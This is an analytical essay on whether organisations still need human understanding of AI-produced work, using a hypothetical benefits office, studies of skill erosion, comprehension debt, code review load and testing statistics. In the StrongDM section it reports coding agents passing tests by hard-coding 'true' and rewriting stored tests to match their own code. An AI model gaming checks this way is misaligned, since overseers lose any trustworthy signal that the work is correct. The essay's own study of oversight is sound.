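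The students were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have been more aware of what they were missing. Those with AI rated their learning lower than those without it did, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. People may notice that they are learning less and still take the easier option, particularly when they have to finish quickly.

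Other research is mixed. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students that had not yet been peer reviewed, as further evidence that AI leads students to skip the mental work of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a study by Contractor and Reves in which people who asked AI for explanations worked more efficiently and did as well or better in a supervised test without it. The paper predicts that the effects will vary with the task, people's experience and how much of the thinking they leave to the assistant. It proposes looking for a dose-response relationship, in which people who delegate more remember less.

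Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant if its display was so clear that they did not have to think about what it showed. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a display that made checking easy helped people catch more of the AI's errors. If Bainbridge was right, the same kind of display could help the benefits officer catch errors now but leave her knowing less about payroll a year later. None of these studies followed people long enough to test this.

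### When losing a skill does no harm

People have always given up skills when machines made them unnecessary, and most of these losses matter little. An officer who can't do long division on paper can still tell that a March income is too high. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search. An organisation that tried to preserve every skill its staff once had would waste a lot of time they could spend on the families.

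Some tools also help people learn. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally. The study used past records from only six doctors, so this is weak evidence. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* provides stronger evidence from an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those without help improved by less than 2%. The hints were about as effective as those written by human tutors.

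A person may also be able to oversee work she can no longer do, just as an editor can find a plot hole in a novel she could never have written. Lin and colleagues' Cognitive Integrity Threshold allows for this. Bainbridge herself thought that special training or displays could teach an operator how a complicated process ought to behave. The operator could then know what to look for without running the process by hand.

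The programming trial gives a reason to doubt that people can learn to oversee work without doing it. People who wrote their own code learned more about finding errors, apparently because they had made more of them. If officers learn to recognise miscounted wages by occasionally miscounting them, an office that automates the routine calculations may also deprive them of training for the review.

No study described here directly tests whether people who stop doing a task become worse at catching the software's mistakes. The endoscopists were looking for growths, and the students and programmers answered questions on their own. In a better experiment, some officers would calculate families' income themselves for six months while others approved the software's figures. Researchers would then insert errors into the recommendations that both groups reviewed. If both groups caught about the same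 number of errors, the office would not need to worry that officers no longer do the calculations.

### The losses that matter to a reviewer

In the benefits office, lost situation awareness is a minor problem. An officer who has not followed a family's case for a year can catch up by reading the file, and the payment can continue while she reads. The loss matters much more to a pilot or to someone supervising a self-driving car, who may have only seconds to find out what is happening.

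A skill that decays is a bigger problem for the office, because reading the file does not help an officer who has forgotten what to look for. The experiment with airline pilots suggests that the vulnerable part is the reasoning, which review also requires. The fourth premise is only that understanding decays, but the case for paying to prevent this also depends on how long recovery takes. If officers recovered after two weeks of reading files, the office could reasonably let the skill lapse and retrain them when necessary, provided it noticed the need in time. But thousands of families could lose money during a recovery that took a year. Nobody seems to have measured recovery time for work like the officer's.

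The safeguard argument is strongest for skills that people never acquire, because the evidence comes from randomised trials and retraining can't restore something an officer never knew. But these trials tested how people learn, so they do not show that an experienced officer must read every file in full. They support giving new officers cases to work out for themselves before they see the software's answer, which would take far less time than spending twenty minutes on each of the 300 files that arrive every day.

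## How organisations lose track of their own systems

An organisation can lose its understanding of a system even if nobody who has worked on it forgets anything. If the three programmers who wrote the benefits office's income calculation moved to other jobs, nobody at the office would know why it counts wages in the month they are received. The office might also hand the software over to a supplier, fail to record the reason for a rule, or acquire new code faster than its staff can read it. Bloomfield mentions outsourcing, dependence on supply chains and the loss of expertise between generations as causes of the same problem in safety engineering.

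### Naur's living and dead programs

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding rather than the program itself. He called this understanding a *theory*, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change the program when the world changes.

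One of Naur's examples concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written one that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B received the program with notes, a lot of written discussion of its design, and advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed to patch new pieces onto the compiler when its existing structure, which the documentation discussed at length, could already do the work. Members of group A spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

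Naur concluded that documents can't convey a program's theory. Changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he thought nobody could reduce such resemblances to rules. New programmers therefore have to learn the theory by working closely with people who already have it, much as people learn an instrument from a teacher. When the team that has the theory breaks up, the program dies, in Naur's terms. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. The benefits office might discover that its program is dead when a new law requires it to count back pay in the months when people earned it.

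If Naur is right, a system can produce good results when nobody understands it any more, as the safeguard argument claims. But his evidence is a few cases that he knew at first or second hand. They do not establish his claim that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Group B finished its compiler, and nobody tested how the group would have done with more time and no advice. Naur also recommends that a new team discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh, which he thinks may cost no more than reviving it. This supports the cost view now that AI can write code cheaply, because an office that can replace a program in a week loses less when the old one dies. The new team would still have to find out what the program was supposed to do.

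### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to taking out a loan, because it saves time now but slows later changes. Programmers call this *technical debt*. In *The real problem with AI coding* (2025), Sanglé-Ferrière credits Jason Gorman with the newer term *comprehension debt*. The software engineer Addy Osmani helped popularise it in *Comprehension Debt* (2026), using it for the gap between the code in a system and the code that anyone understands.

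Osmani thinks comprehension debt is harder to notice than technical debt. Programmers often take on technical debt deliberately and know roughly where it is, and they notice when it slows their work. Comprehension debt can build up while the code looks clean and passes its tests. It comes from hundreds of reviews in which the code seemed fine and another change was waiting, so nobody has to decide to take it on.

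Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses the term *cognitive debt* for the erosion of a team's shared understanding. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she distinguishes it from technical debt and from *intent debt*, the lack of recorded goals, limits and reasons. The table adds hypothetical examples from the benefits office.

| Debt | What is lacking | In the benefits office |
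|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code that is easy to change | Nine parts of the program each contain their own copy of the income calculation |
| Cognitive | Shared understanding among people | Nobody can predict what a new rule on pay dates would affect |
| Intent | Recorded goals, limits and reasons | Nobody wrote down why wages count in the month they arrive |

Storey's main example is a team of students in her entrepreneurship course. They had been adding features quickly, but by the eighth week even simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

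This is an anecdote about one team of beginners, with no comparison team working without AI. Students got stuck on their projects long before AI could write code. The team's code may also have been messy, as they said, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from poor understanding. Osmani relies on discussions among engineers, on Storey's students and on Shen and Tamkin's trial, which tested individuals learning a library, not teams. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that studies of whether people understand particular pieces of software remain rare. He, Agarwal and colleagues, whose study of a software company appears below, cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues that found no disadvantage when later developers extended code written with AI. This is evidence against the claim that such code is harder to work on, but the experiment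 did not test what happens to a team that loses its understanding over several years.

The terms are also unsettled. Kosmyna and colleagues use "cognitive debt" for an effect on individuals. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found the weakest connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. Osmani's gap grows with every line of code that nobody reads, even if nobody will ever need to understand it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) uses a better definition, the gap between the understanding people have and what their present or future work requires. By that definition, code that an office will never have to change, check or explain adds no cognitive debt, but the office has to guess which code that is.

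### More changes than people can read

Measurements from one company show how output can outgrow review. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of *pull requests* merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can read before anyone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

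The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, going from covering about 19% of changes to 84%. The table applies these figures to a starting volume of 100 changes.

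| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change | 89 | about 211 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| No person reviewed the change | 11 | about 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the reviewers' extra work was approving changes without comment.

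He and colleagues did not measure reading time. If each developer spent the same number of hours on review while output per developer grew 2.09 times, each change would get about 48% of its former review time (1 ÷ 2.09). The company's totals also give about 48%, with 1.5 times as many reviewers for 3.1 times as many changes. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line would fall to a little over a quarter of its former level.

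The share of changes that were *reverts*, which undo earlier changes that caused trouble, fell slightly over the period, so it gives no sign that more faulty code got through. The share of proposed changes that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. A manager who holds the cost view could conclude that the missing human review had not been worth much. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps people had never caught many faults.

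A defender of the safeguard argument would read the same figures differently. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault and traces it to that change, and a team that understands its code less well may be slower at both. Developers can also repair a fault without reverting anything. He et al. estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all changes grew 1.8 times, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Even a program that was dead in Naur's sense could have a low revert rate until someone needed to change it.

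He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out other harms, because many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to reverts. That seems right. The manager has good evidence that the company could cut the share of changes people reviewed without an immediate rise in reverts. But nobody tested what the developers understood before or after, so the study cannot show whether their understanding declined or whether a decline would matter later. It also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

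Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and developers who used AI reviewers did not find it easier to keep up. According to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many AI-written changes get no review, and people often steer the AI agent instead of independently checking its code. Litt might count some of that steering as participation, but it doesn't give the code a second reader.

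### An accounting firm that switched off its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with 16 people to study what happened when an organisation suddenly needed understanding it no longer had, which a flat revert rate can't show. The organisation, an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, bought software in 2008 to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. These assets lose value, and the accounts and the tax return may treat that loss differently, so an accountant has to track the difference from year to year. The software did this automatically and produced finished tax forms. The accountants found it extremely reliable.

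The firm tried to maintain its expertise by asking one accountant to keep up with the rules and teach the others. The software could also display the logic behind its figures. But the other accountants rarely looked at these explanations, and one recalled not paying attention during the training. Managers never assessed anyone's skills. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant replied that they came from the software's report. The benefits officer who can only say that the system recommended stopping a payment is in the same position.

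In 2015, the firm replaced the software with a general accounting system to make its IT more uniform. Its managers did not know how much work the old software had been doing. The accountant who had taught the others disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in balance sheets. Nobody had entered the depreciation differences, because the accountants had not known that the old software entered them or that anyone needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to trace the error. It then made training compulsory, and the accountants studied old cases and wrote manuals. By mid-2017, their skills were clearly improving.

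The firm lost understanding because experienced accountants forgot how to do the work, two newer ones had never learned its finer points, and the best-informed person left. Only the departure would still have happened if everyone had kept their skills. The evidence comes from people's recollections, with no test of skills before or after, and one firm is too small a sample to show how common the problem is. Still, two years is a useful rough figure for how long recovery can take in office work.

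The software gave the firm seven years of faster work with fewer errors, and the trouble began when managers removed it while it was still working, so the case does not show that buying it was a mistake. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered automated software highly beneficial. A complete list of what the old software did would probably have prevented the errors, but the person who left may have been the one best placed to write it. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, accepts that organisations must let obsolete skills go, but sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand. The accountants at this firm were legally responsible for their clients' reports throughout.

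### Why the saving is easier to see than the loss

A manager can see the saving from less reading almost at once in her own budget. The loss may come years later, if at all, and much of it may fall on other people. Suppose the benefits office cuts reading time from twenty minutes a file to five. With 300 files a day, it saves 75 hours of reading daily. At the invented price used earlier, 20 for twenty minutes, that is 4,500 a day, or about 1.1 million a year.

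Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a serious fault that officers who barely read the files would notice months later than officers who read them in full. If the delay costs families and the office 20 million, the average loss is 2 million a year, and the cut is a bad bargain. But a manager who stays for three years has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of leaving before any such fault occurs, with three years of savings to her credit. If the delay costs only 5 million, the average loss is 0.5 million a year, and the cut is a good bargain. In most years the manager would see the same good results in either case, so she can't tell from them whether the cut was right.

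In the accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe, the software improved performance and caused no visible harm, so managers saw no business reason to enforce the training that might have preserved people's skills. At the software company, the target counted merged changes but not how many of them people had read. Even technical debt, which is easier to see, gets little attention. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025), developers admit that they "sneak in" repairs during maintenance because leaders rarely approve time for them.

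This incentive does not prove that organisations spend too little on understanding. Employees whose jobs depend on rare knowledge have a reason to exaggerate its value, so managers are right to be somewhat sceptical of them. Storey also accepts that a team may deliberately take on cognitive debt to work faster, and whether that is wise depends partly on how well other checks can replace understanding. Outside pressure can also encourage organisations to maintain understanding, as in hospitals, where society expects doctors to stay competent whatever the software can do.

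### Understanding spread across a team

A team can understand a system well enough even if no member understands all of it. Storey notes that software has never required one person to understand the whole, and that large systems have always depended on people who each know a part. But those people may miss a fault if they don't combine what they know. Suppose an engineer at the benefits office knows that the software counts wages by the date they arrive, and a payroll specialist knows that employers often pay several months of arrears at once. If they never discuss it, the office will keep stopping the wrong payments, even though its staff know enough between them to find the back-pay fault.

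The specialists need *transactive memory*, which is knowledge of who knows what. Storey worries that teams lose it as people ask an AI system instead of a colleague. Each specialist must also know a little of the other's subject, or the engineer would never think to ask how employers pay arrears. People also need the authority, and sometimes a duty, to pass on what they know, as the Horizon prosecutions showed.

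The connections also have to survive when people leave. If one employee in five leaves each year, an office with a single expert has a 20% chance of losing its expertise within the year. With three experts, the chance of losing them all is 0.8% if they leave independently of one another. But a single decision can drive several people out, and the accounting firm's expert left over the same decision that made the expertise necessary. Zhu and colleagues therefore include the ability to renew understanding as members change in their account of group understanding. They propose that organisations test whether a handover has worked, but they support their proposals with hypothetical cases and have no evidence yet that these are effective.

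Written records can help connect people, particularly by preserving reasons that nobody could reconstruct later. But group B had excellent documentation and still misused the compiler's structure. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool that is meant to combine records with the effort of learning. AI suggests material for a guided path through a system's purpose, design decisions and code. People then decide what matters and write the explanation, because doing so helps them understand the system. The tool is a prototype demonstrated on its own code, so nobody yet knows how much it helps a team that no longer understands its system.

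In the same paper, Storey describes cognitive debt as a state in which nobody on the team can say with confidence how the system works or what a change to it would do. An office could test for this by asking the engineer, the payroll specialist and an officer to predict together which families' payments would change if the software spread back pay over the months when people earned it. It could then make the change in a copy of the system and compare the result with their prediction. If each of them did well when tested alone but the group's prediction was wrong, the office would need to improve how they work together, and more individual training would probably not help.

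## Whether testing, proof or track record can replace understanding

An organisation can do without understanding a system if it has another way to establish that the system works. The manager of the benefits office could rely on tests, a long run of good results, or a mathematical proof that the software follows the income rule. The threat of liability would give her office a reason to choose whichever protects families at the lowest cost. If one of these does a job as well as an officer would, the third premise of the safeguard argument is false for that job.

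### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and nobody is certain why it helps. Patients did not have to wait for an explanation, because experience showed that the drugs worked.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who were not.

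These cases are good evidence for the cost view. When people know little about the causes at work, a careful trial is a better guide than an expert's explanation, and insisting on an explanation can lead to deaths. Engineers, by contrast, know the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge design will stand. Payroll is more like bridge-building than medicine, because people wrote the income rule and an officer can trace the March figure to a payslip in minutes. The medical cases therefore do not show that she should ignore an explanation she can get so easily.

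Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply to medical AI a theory called *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and another colleague, Formanek, had set out earlier for computer simulations. On this theory, people are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Hospital staff could trust an AI that calculates chemotherapy doses without being able to follow its calculations. They would need evidence of four kinds:

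- comparisons of its results with known solutions and experimental data;
- checks on whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a quirk of its simplifications;
- its history of successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

They also argue against relying on software to explain other software. Suppose the office buys a second program that describes how the first one reaches its recommendations. The description helps only if it is accurate, but the second program may be just as opaque, so the office needs a reason to trust that one too. This is a serious problem for automatically generated explanations, but much less of a problem for an officer who compares the March total with the payslips, because she is checking the software against outside evidence.

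Durán and Jongsma leave room for disagreement about how to act on a reliable result. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. The expert's judgement is also one of the four kinds of evidence, so the theory still depends on people who understand the subject, though they don't have to look at every case.

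### When a good record stops applying

A reliable system can become unreliable when conditions change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory operates in one postcode, so the algorithm correctly classes unclear scans from patients who live there as serious. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still classes those scans as serious, so surgeons remove tumours that would never have threatened anyone. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the mistake.

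They point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. The benefits software might become less reliable even if it didn't change, for example if a large employer began paying overtime three months late. The office's record could also look better than it is. If half of the families whose payments stop by mistake never appeal, an error rate based on successful appeals will be at most half the true rate.

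A model's good record on one question can also mislead people who use the model to answer another. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted more accurately than the alternatives which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could do without intensive care might have killed them. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could see and adjust.

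Someone who holds the cost view can instead conclude that people should use a system only for the exact decision on which it has been tested. A trial in which the ranking determined who received intensive care would have exposed the danger, but it would also have put patients at risk. Anyone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could have seen the problem beforehand, without that risk.

### The double-standard objection

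The manager could also object that critics ask more of software than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that these critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may be swayed within seconds by an applicant's smart clothes and later sincerely give a different reason, yet nobody demands a record of what happened in the officer's brain.

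Zerilli and colleagues think that software should give the kind of reasons people give each other. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires. "Mary stayed at home because she is saving for a house" is a good explanation, even though it leaves out her neurons. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) makes a similar point about hiring committees, which may tell a candidate that his references were unconvincing without describing what happened in anyone's brain. It adds that a hidden decision process threatens people's autonomy whether a person or a machine makes the decision, so the demand for reasons applies equally to both.

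Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but he argues that what matters is what their hidden processes might do. Human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them with different goals and data, so their hidden processes could produce new kinds of harm, including new forms of discrimination and the destruction of humanity that some writers fear. A plausible reason offered afterwards would only make such harms harder to notice. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

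Hill exaggerates how uniform people are, since even insurance underwriters at one company priced identical cases very differently. But he is right that human failings are more familiar. Tribunals have long experience of tired or prejudiced officials, and much less of software that mistakes three months' wages for one month's. A software fault can also harm every family in the same position, whereas a prejudiced officer harms only those whose files she handles. However, an auditor who finds the fault can have it corrected for every family affected.

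The objection is stronger against demands for full technical transparency than against the safeguard argument, which rarely requires a reviewer to understand a system's inner workings. An officer who says "the March figure includes back pay" gives the kind of reason Zerilli and colleagues recommend. They have a good answer, though, to anyone who trusts an officer's hunch but rejects well-tested software merely because its workings are hidden.

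### How many clean trials it takes

Testing is the most practical substitute, and a short calculation gives the strength of the evidence it provides. Suppose the office tests *n* files, chosen independently, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is the rate at which

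*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. The table applies this rule to the benefits office, assuming an officer takes twenty minutes to check each file.

| Highest error rate the office will accept | Clean files needed | Reading time | Time for that many files to arrive |
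|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 500 hours | 5 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 hours | 100 working days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 hours | 40 years |

The first row strongly supports the cost view. With 500 hours of reading, the office can rule out an error rate above 1 in 500, whereas reading every file would take 500 hours every week. The system has to be considerably better than that limit to be likely to pass, because one with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 500 would produce 1,500 clean files only about once in twenty attempts. Even if the office finds two or three errors, it learns roughly how often the system is wrong.

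The test counts only the errors that someone recognises. In the example used throughout, officers who read the whole file notice only half of the errors. If each error has a 50% chance of going unnoticed, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, and 1,500 apparently clean files rule out only rates above 1 in 250. The test therefore still depends on people who understand payroll, but they have to read only 1,500 files instead of the 75,000 that arrive in a year.

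The test files must also resemble the files that the system will handle. A sample from June is a poor guide to March if most employers settle their arrears in March. The office may have to repeat the test after a software update, because the earlier results came from a different program. The average error rate can also be low when the rate for a small group is high. If one family in 1,000 has a parent who works abroad, a test of 30,000 files will include about 30 such families. If the test finds no errors in those 30 files, the office can rule out only error rates above about 10% for such families, even though the limit for everyone is 1 in 10,000. The office could test more of these families' files, but only if somebody suspects that working abroad makes a difference.

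When a single failure could kill hundreds of people, testing can't provide enough evidence. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this for one flight computer would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running at once would still need more than three centuries.

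Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They also worked out how little confidence a clean record justifies without other evidence. If engineers initially consider every failure rate equally plausible, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of running for another *s* hours without failing. A computer with 10,000 clean hours therefore has only an even chance of completing the next 10,000 without a failure.

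Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no combination of testing, modelling and good engineering practice could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion for complex software. This also weakens the safeguard argument, since an engineer who understands the design can't demonstrate that rate either. The benefits office does not need such extreme reliability, because it can repay a family that loses a month's money and may be able to repair some of the other harm.

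### Software that nobody reads

StrongDM, a company that builds security software, has tried to develop software without anyone reading the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's co-founder and technology chief, sets out two rules for a team formed in July 2025: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". AI agents write the program from a specification, test it and revise it until it passes. Willison, who had seen a demonstration, says the approach is called Dark Factory, after the writer Dan Shapiro's term for the level of AI adoption at which nobody looks at the code.

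The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", and it could rewrite tests stored alongside the program to match whatever the program did. So the team wrote *scenarios*, descriptions of what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code, much as a teacher keeps exam questions from students. A language model judges the results, and the team measures *satisfaction*, the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy a user.

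The team built imitations of services its software connects to, including Slack and Google Drive, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services. At 1,000 an hour, 30,000 runs would take 30 hours, so the number of trials needed is no longer much of an obstacle.

The rule of three does not apply directly to those runs, because many may be variations on the same few situations rather than independent trials. If an imitation of Slack handles some rare case differently from Slack, the software can pass every run and still fail when customers use it. The language model that judges the results may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code. If it approves 5% of bad results, more runs will not reveal them.

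McCarthy gives no figures for defects and no comparison with code that people reviewed. The article is therefore good evidence that a company can work this way, but it does not show whether the software is as safe as it would otherwise have been. The substitute also costs money. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage, or $250,000 per engineer over 250 working days.

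Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) observes that a StrongDM team building security infrastructure now treats human review as an obstacle rather than a safeguard. It argues that this reverses how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is unprepared for it. A court could still hold StrongDM liable for a defect, but if nobody has read the code, the company may have to ask another AI agent what went wrong.

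### Coding agents and compilers

Programmers have always relied on things they do not understand. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, calls abstraction "a license to forget". A programmer doesn't read the machine instructions a compiler produces, just as a driver doesn't think about the engine. Nobody can keep the compiler, the operating system and the physics of the processor in mind while writing an app. Forgetting the lower layers leaves room to think about the higher ones, so people should aim to understand the layer that matters for the decision they are making.

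Haldar also objects to the word "debt" in cognitive debt. People take out mortgages to buy houses decades before they could pay cash, and investors call borrowing *leverage* because it magnifies both gains and losses. A new company that has to find customers before its money runs out may be right to release code it barely understands.

This is a fair defence of the new company. But a borrower with a mortgage knows how much he owes, while a team may not discover how little it understands until it has to change something. The borrower who can't repay also loses his own house. If the benefits office takes the same risk and fails, much of the loss falls on families who had no say in it.

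Haldar accepts that agents are not yet compilers in most cases, because they still make mistakes that people have to catch. Another difference might remain even if agents improve. A program in a conventional language has a defined meaning that the compiler must preserve, while a request in English usually leaves choices open. If asked to "add up each family's income for the month", one agent might count wages when they arrive and another when the parent earned them. Both would be following the request, but only one would stop the mother's payment.

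A team can safely throw away compiled code because compiling the program again produces code that behaves the same way. If the team throws away an agent's code and keeps only the English request, it loses the agent's decisions about everything the request left open, and the agent may decide differently next time. Compilers also have many users, who together find most of the serious faults, and specialists who fix those faults. Code that an agent writes for one benefits office may be used nowhere else.

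The comparison works better as specifications become more exact and tests more thorough. Haldar thinks that for some kinds of app, the specification is already what people should keep, and an agent can regenerate the code. That seems plausible for a charting tool, because anyone can see a bad result. Even with a flawless agent, the office would still need someone who understood the specification well enough to see that "income for the month" was ambiguous, though that person would have to read a page instead of a program.

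Haldar does not defend the current arrangement, in which people supervise agents that are almost good enough. Citing Bainbridge, he argues that people are terrible monitors. This supports the manager's doubts about the twenty-minute review, but it doesn't show that she can safely drop the review before the software is good enough to do without it.

### What a checked proof establishes

A proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tested. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, unless the checker has a fault. Nobody has to understand why the conclusion is true. Engineers can use the same method to prove that a program always has a stated property. Proof is the strongest substitute for understanding because it doesn't depend on sampling or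 on how often a rare case occurs.

A proof establishes only the statement that someone chose to prove. Suppose the office has proved that its software never recommends stopping a payment unless the income recorded for that month is over the limit. Even though the proof and the checker are correct, the mother still loses her payment in March, because wages she earned in another month were recorded in March. The office needed to prove a statement about the month in which she earned the wages.

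A statement can also be true but useless. The office might prove that a family's payment continues whenever its file is marked "disputed". If the system never adds that mark, the statement is true of every file but protects nobody. More generally, Bloomfield says that proving safety-critical software correct would greatly increase confidence in it, but engineers would still have to ask whether the models behind the proof apply to the real world, whether they had formulated the right properties, and whether the tools themselves had faults.

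These gaps leave people much less to understand. A statement about payments may fit on one page even when the program runs to thousands, and the office can check that it gives the expected answers on old cases. The mother's file would reveal the mistake at once, but somebody would have to think of trying a file with back pay, just as somebody had to think of showing the wolf detector a husky in the snow.

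Mathematics is a purer case because its results often have no users whom an error could hurt. According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, along with material supporting the proofs. Mathematicians don't need to go through a proof step by step if a proof assistant has checked it, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If no proof assistant has checked the result, they have to check the reasoning as well.

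Some mathematicians worry more about losing human understanding than about errors. Zhu and colleagues cite a warning by winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that using problems as a benchmark for AI may favour producing solutions over developing human understanding. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called for a return to a science that "centers human understanding". Even a perfect proof checker would not resolve this concern, because it would confirm that a theorem is true, while many mathematicians want to know why it is true and what else the idea behind it could explain.

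### What understanding is for when nothing needs correcting

Zhu and colleagues ask what purposes understanding would still serve if AI produced and checked results more reliably than people could. They distinguish four. *Effective action* means achieving a goal that people have already accepted, and it includes finding and correcting faults, so good substitutes could most easily replace understanding for this purpose. The other three purposes do not depend on anyone correcting an error.

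*Reflective agency* is deciding what to pursue. Someone who comes to understand what different careers involve may change her mind about which one she wants, even if she had accurate advice about each. *Collective governance* is making decisions together. Representatives of a community need to know who would benefit from a public investment, who would bear the risks and who has the authority to decide. *Epistemic value* is the value of understanding something for its own sake, as when someone studies an AI-written proof out of curiosity.

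The cost view is compatible with much of this. If understanding is a benefit in its own right, a manager can count it among the results she pays for and compare it with other uses of the money. Zhu and colleagues accept that understanding takes resources, that people may reasonably delegate, and that nobody needs to understand every discovery. They offer no evidence about how much people would gain from understanding.

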